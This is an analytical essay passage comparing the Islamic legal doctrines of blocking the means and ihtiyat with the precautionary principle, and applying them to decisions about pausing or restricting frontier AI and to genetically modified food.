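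The reviewer complains that Steel never explains what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare an economic catastrophe with a medical one. For AI, the result could depend on the definition. In the earlier invented case, a two-year delay postpones cures and so leads to 500,000 deaths. If the loss of 100,000 lives counts as a catastrophe, a rule against catastrophes would both support the delay and forbid it. If only the loss of 10 million lives counts, the delay is consistent. A rule that developers must isolate their hacking tests from the internet would be consistent on either definition.

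### Point by point

| | Blocking the means | Precautionary principle |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers action** | A lawful act that leads to something forbidden | A threat to the environment or, under Wingspread, to health |
| **Likelihood required** | Usually certain or predominant, though Malikis also act on frequent harm | Less than scientific proof |
| **Role of severity** | Jurists weigh it against benefit, but most do not let it lower the likelihood required | Rio requires serious or irreversible damage, Wingspread only a threat of harm |
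| **Burden of proof** | On whoever wants to restrict the act | On the proponent under Wingspread |
| **What counts as harm** | Anything the law forbids, including harm to religion and morals | Damage to the environment or health |
| **Who decides** | Jurists advise, and judges or rulers enforce | Mainly governments |
| **Response** | Often a ban, sometimes liability | Cost-effective measures under Rio, which may stop well short of a ban |

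Several scholars nevertheless equate the two. Al-Suway'i (2010) does so in the English title *The principle of Sadd ad Dhari‛a (precautionary measures) and its modern applications*. *Application of Sadd al Dharai Theory in Curbing the Climate Change* assesses Malaysian environmental policy by the precautionary principle "from the perspective of" blocking the means. Ijaiya (2018), in *Sustainable Development*, goes further and says that the precautionary principle in Islamic law derives from blocking the means. As proof, Ijaiya cites the Quran's ban on saying *ra'ina* to the Prophet and the Prophet's ban on lenders accepting gifts from their debtors.

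Ijaiya also explains that the precautionary approach makes developers show that a project will not harm the environment, and describes the Nigerian law that requires an impact assessment before certain projects begin. Under Wingspread, a company may build a factory if it proves the factory safe, whereas the ban on debtors' gifts applies even to a gift proven innocent. Blocking the means can therefore be stricter than the precautionary principle once jurists have established a pattern of harm. Before then it is more lenient, because the burden of proof is on the objector.

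The difference over what counts as harm also matters for AI. A jurist could block a chatbot that issues fatwas because it might weaken religious learning, even if it never injured anyone. Reaching that result from the Rio or Wingspread wording would require stretching it. The wider definition of harm protects things that believers value, but it makes predictions harder to check. Chemists can measure the pollution in a river, but people who disagree about religion may not agree that men and women working together is a harm.

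### Probable harm and unknown probability

The main contrast seems to be that jurists require harm to be probable before they block a means, whereas the precautionary principle is for cases in which nobody knows the probability. Decision theorists call it *risk* when the probability is known and *uncertainty* when it is not. For example, someone drawing a ball from a bag of ten faces a one-in-ten risk of drawing red if exactly one ball is known to be red, but faces uncertainty if nobody knows how many are red.

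This contrast is too simple for the weak version of the precautionary principle. Suppose scientists think that a chemical will very probably destroy a fishery but cannot prove it. Principle 15 applies because they lack full certainty, and a jurist could block the chemical because the harm meets the standard of dominant probability. Jurists did not require certainty for most practical rulings, so they have little reason to reject Principle 15.

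Precaution, too, can apply when probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst outcome. Someone who cannot assign probabilities may choose pessimistically, as if the odds were bad, while someone who knows the odds may still give worse outcomes extra weight. Steel also applies precaution to both known risks and uncertainty.

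Even the strong version does not apply to every conceivable harm. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars of the principle all seem to agree that it covers only realistic possibilities and not "a far-fetched fantasy". The Majalla's rule against mere supposition excludes much the same fears.

The two approaches still differ on dangers that are realistic but have no track record. Malikis knew from observing the market that the credit sales they blocked were often, though not usually, disguised loans, but no one has observed a superintelligence. A jurist with no grounds for calling catastrophe probable, or even frequent, would normally leave the presumption of permissibility in place, whereas a regulator who followed Wingspread would require the developer to prove the system safe.

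A jurist might try to narrow this gap by treating an unknown probability as even doubt. Al-Nawawi forbade pilgrims to sail when drowning was as likely as a safe crossing, so his reasoning would then forbid releasing the system. But the term normally means that the evidence is balanced, which is different from having no evidence. If jurists treated every unknown probability as 50 per cent, they would have to forbid most inventions that could conceivably kill someone.

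### Ihtiyat

Ihtiyat, or precaution in legal doubt, may be a closer counterpart to the precautionary principle because it starts from doubt rather than a prediction. Abdeen's Arabic article *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Principle of Precaution* (2025) collects several definitions of ihtiyat. One defines it as doing whatever makes a person certain of having fulfilled a duty. One proof for ihtiyat is a hadith that tells Muslims to leave what makes them doubt for what does not.

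#### Doubt about the law and doubt about the facts

Doubt can be about the law or about the facts. A man who knows how a camera works may still wonder whether God forbids photographs, and he can be safe by taking none. Another man may know that impure water cannot be used for ablution but wonder whether something impure fell into his jug, which he cannot settle by reading scripture.

Most of the doubt about the danger from advanced AI concerns the facts. Jurists need to know whether a given system might exterminate people, which would clearly be forbidden. The law is also partly in doubt, because jurists have not settled whether a developer may expose everyone to a small chance of death. A ruling on one question would leave the other open.

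#### Abdeen's limits

Abdeen accepts precaution only within limits. It must not contradict a definitive text, cause undue hardship, encourage obsessive doubt or permanently stop a lawful activity. Abdeen also reserves it for high-stakes matters, such as criminal penalties, divorce and inheritance. If one extends these limits to advanced AI, a catastrophe would easily be serious enough to justify precaution. A permanent ban on all AI would go too far, but a pause on one dangerous kind of system might not.

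Abdeen's examples do not always respect the limits. Abdeen advises a worshipper who is unsure of his ritual purity to wash again, and supports this with a hadith telling him to ignore the doubt until he hears a sound or notices a smell. But the hadith supports the opposite rule, that certainty is not overruled by doubt. Mistakes about ablution are also far less serious than mistakes about divorce. Officials setting AI policy could make the same error by demanding extra precautions whenever they feel uneasy, without asking whether they have evidence or how much is at stake.

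Abdeen asks whether a machine that issues fatwas can exercise ihtiyat (precaution) properly. The article does not apply ihtiyat to the dangers of AI, and describes superintelligence as still largely theoretical. Abdeen thinks machines will tend to be too strict when no text gives a clear answer. For example, to be safe, a system might forbid a complicated financial contract when a human jurist would see that the public interest favoured leniency. Machines are also poor at judging what a husband meant by ambiguous words of divorce. Abdeen therefore wants jurists to supervise such systems and make the final decision.

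These concerns are reasonable, but Abdeen reports no test of whether machines are stricter. Researchers could put the same hundred questions to several chatbots and several muftis and compare the answers. A chatbot might also be too lenient, for instance if its developer had trained it to please users.

#### Whether ihtiyat is the closer match

*A Comparative Study of the Principle of Precaution in Modern Law* (2022), which compares modern law with Iranian and Islamic law, makes the best case for ihtiyat. It identifies two elements in the precautionary principle: a suspected risk and the fear of heavy or irreparable damage. It then distinguishes the principle from the Shia duty to avert probable harm and bases it instead on the rule of precaution in matters of life, honour and substantial property.

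Ihtiyat over life matches the precautionary principle better than blocking the means does on likelihood and severity. It applies even when death is not probable, as in the earlier example of the hunter who sees something move in the bushes. It also becomes more demanding as the stakes rise, whereas al-Shatibi's grades do not. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy also distinguishes the two Islamic doctrines. In its 1995 resolution, it said that blocking the means is not limited to matters that call for "questioning or caution", so jurists may block a means even when nobody doubts where it leads.

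Ihtiyat fits less well as a rule for governments because it is mainly a principle of self-restraint. A man who gives up photography as a precaution restricts only himself, but a state that bans an AI model takes it away from everyone. *A Comparative Study of the Principle of Precaution in Modern Law* deals with this by adding other grounds for legislation, including discretionary punishment and the need to preserve social order. A Muslim government could likewise use ihtiyat to explain why an unproved danger deserves attention and siyasa shar'iyya to make the precaution binding.

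Ihtiyat also presupposes that one course is safe on every reading of a person's duty, as when the hunter lowers his bow. A regulator has no such course if he fears both that a model will kill people and that blocking it will leave patients without a cure.

### Genetically modified food

Muslim scholars have already disagreed about precaution towards genetically modified crops, a technology with uncertain long-term effects. The crops may feed more people, but critics worry about allergies, toxicity and damage to other species.

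Al-Attar (2017), in *Food Ethics*, reports that mainstream institutions permit such food if it contains no forbidden ingredients. These institutions include the Islamic Fiqh Council of the Muslim World League (a different body from the academy that ruled on AI), Indonesia's national council of religious scholars and the main North American halal certifier. They argue that no text forbids the technology and that its benefits outweigh any unforeseen harms. But nobody can weigh a harm they have not foreseen, so the claim about benefits is partly a guess, and the argument depends more on the presumption of permissibility.

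Ansari and Zainudin (2013) are more cautious. In *The Islamic perspective of applicability of the precautionary principle in international trade*, they start from the requirement that food be *tayyib*, or wholesome, as well as halal. They connect this requirement with the precautionary principle and complain that exporting countries do not ensure that modified food is safe. This argument is easier to make for food than for software, because jurists have no equally direct text requiring software to meet a positive standard of wholesomeness.

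*Pendekatan Islam dalam Menangani Percanggahan Manfaat dan Risiko Bioteknologi Moden Tumbuhan*, a Malay study of plant biotechnology by Amin, Haron and colleagues, gives three rulings. A product that greatly benefits people and poses no risk to the five protected interests is permitted. A product that demonstrably harms those interests is forbidden. A product that is useful but has uncertain risks cannot be permitted until someone proves whether its benefit or its harm is greater.

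This last ruling resembles Wingspread and effectively reverses the presumption of permissibility. If extended to frontier AI, it would keep a useful model off the market while experts disputed its dangers, whereas the mainstream approach to food would let the developer proceed. The ruling is difficult to apply in practice because some risks become clear only after people use a product. Field trials solve part of this problem for crops. Developers could likewise test a model on isolated computers, though a good result there would not prove that the model was safe elsewhere.

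### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, calls the precautionary principle "hopelessly vague" and "incoherent". A regulator that must avoid anything that threatens serious harm can neither allow a powerful AI system, which could be dangerous, nor block it, which could delay vaccines. Sunstein thinks people overlook this contradiction because they dislike losses more than they value gains, and because they assume that natural things are safer than new ones, an assumption he counters with the example of tobacco.

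Blocking the means is open to the same objection. Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving left many women alone with hired drivers. A jurist who blocked everything that led to women being alone with unrelated men would therefore have had to block both the driving and the ban.

Steel considers several replies to the objection and finds them inadequate. One is to ignore dangers below a fixed level of evidence, much as jurists ignore mere conjecture. This fails when the precaution's own harm also reaches that level, as the seclusion with hired drivers did. Another is to count only the danger the precaution is meant to prevent. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery would then consider infection but not the spread of resistant bacteria, and Steel sees no good reason to leave the bacteria out. A third reply is that harming people is worse than failing to help them. But a regulator who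 issues a ban is also acting, so the duty not to harm applies to the ban too.

Opening the means does not by itself resolve the contradiction Sunstein finds in the precautionary principle. If the same AI system is a means to both cures and mass murder, a jurist has a reason to open the means and a reason to block it.

The maxims on competing harms give a better answer because they weigh the harms on both sides. Article 27 of the Majalla lets a regulator choose the lesser harm. Article 22, which limits what necessity permits to the extent of the need, works much like Steel's efficiency test.

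Article 27 can even handle cases that are awkward for Steel's consistency test. Suppose a version of the precautionary principle applies to anything that might kill more than 1,000 people. A two-month pause in releasing a medical AI would result in 2,000 deaths but prevent an equally likely loss of a million lives. The pause fails the consistency test because those 2,000 deaths trigger the same rule, so Steel would have to choose a version with a higher threshold. A jurist could say that 2,000 deaths are the lesser harm. The rule against killing innocent people need not forbid the pause, because the pause only withholds a treatment.

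This comparison requires some idea of how likely each harm is. Sunstein considers the hardest cases to be products with large benefits and a catastrophic worst outcome whose probability nobody can specify. Even then, a regulator may only need to judge whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below the break-even point, which was 2.5 per cent for the two-year delay. If experts disagree widely, the regulator may be unable to judge even that. Requiring developers to isolate hacking tests has a much lower break-even point because it costs little and delays few cures, so a jurist could support it while the experts still disagreed.
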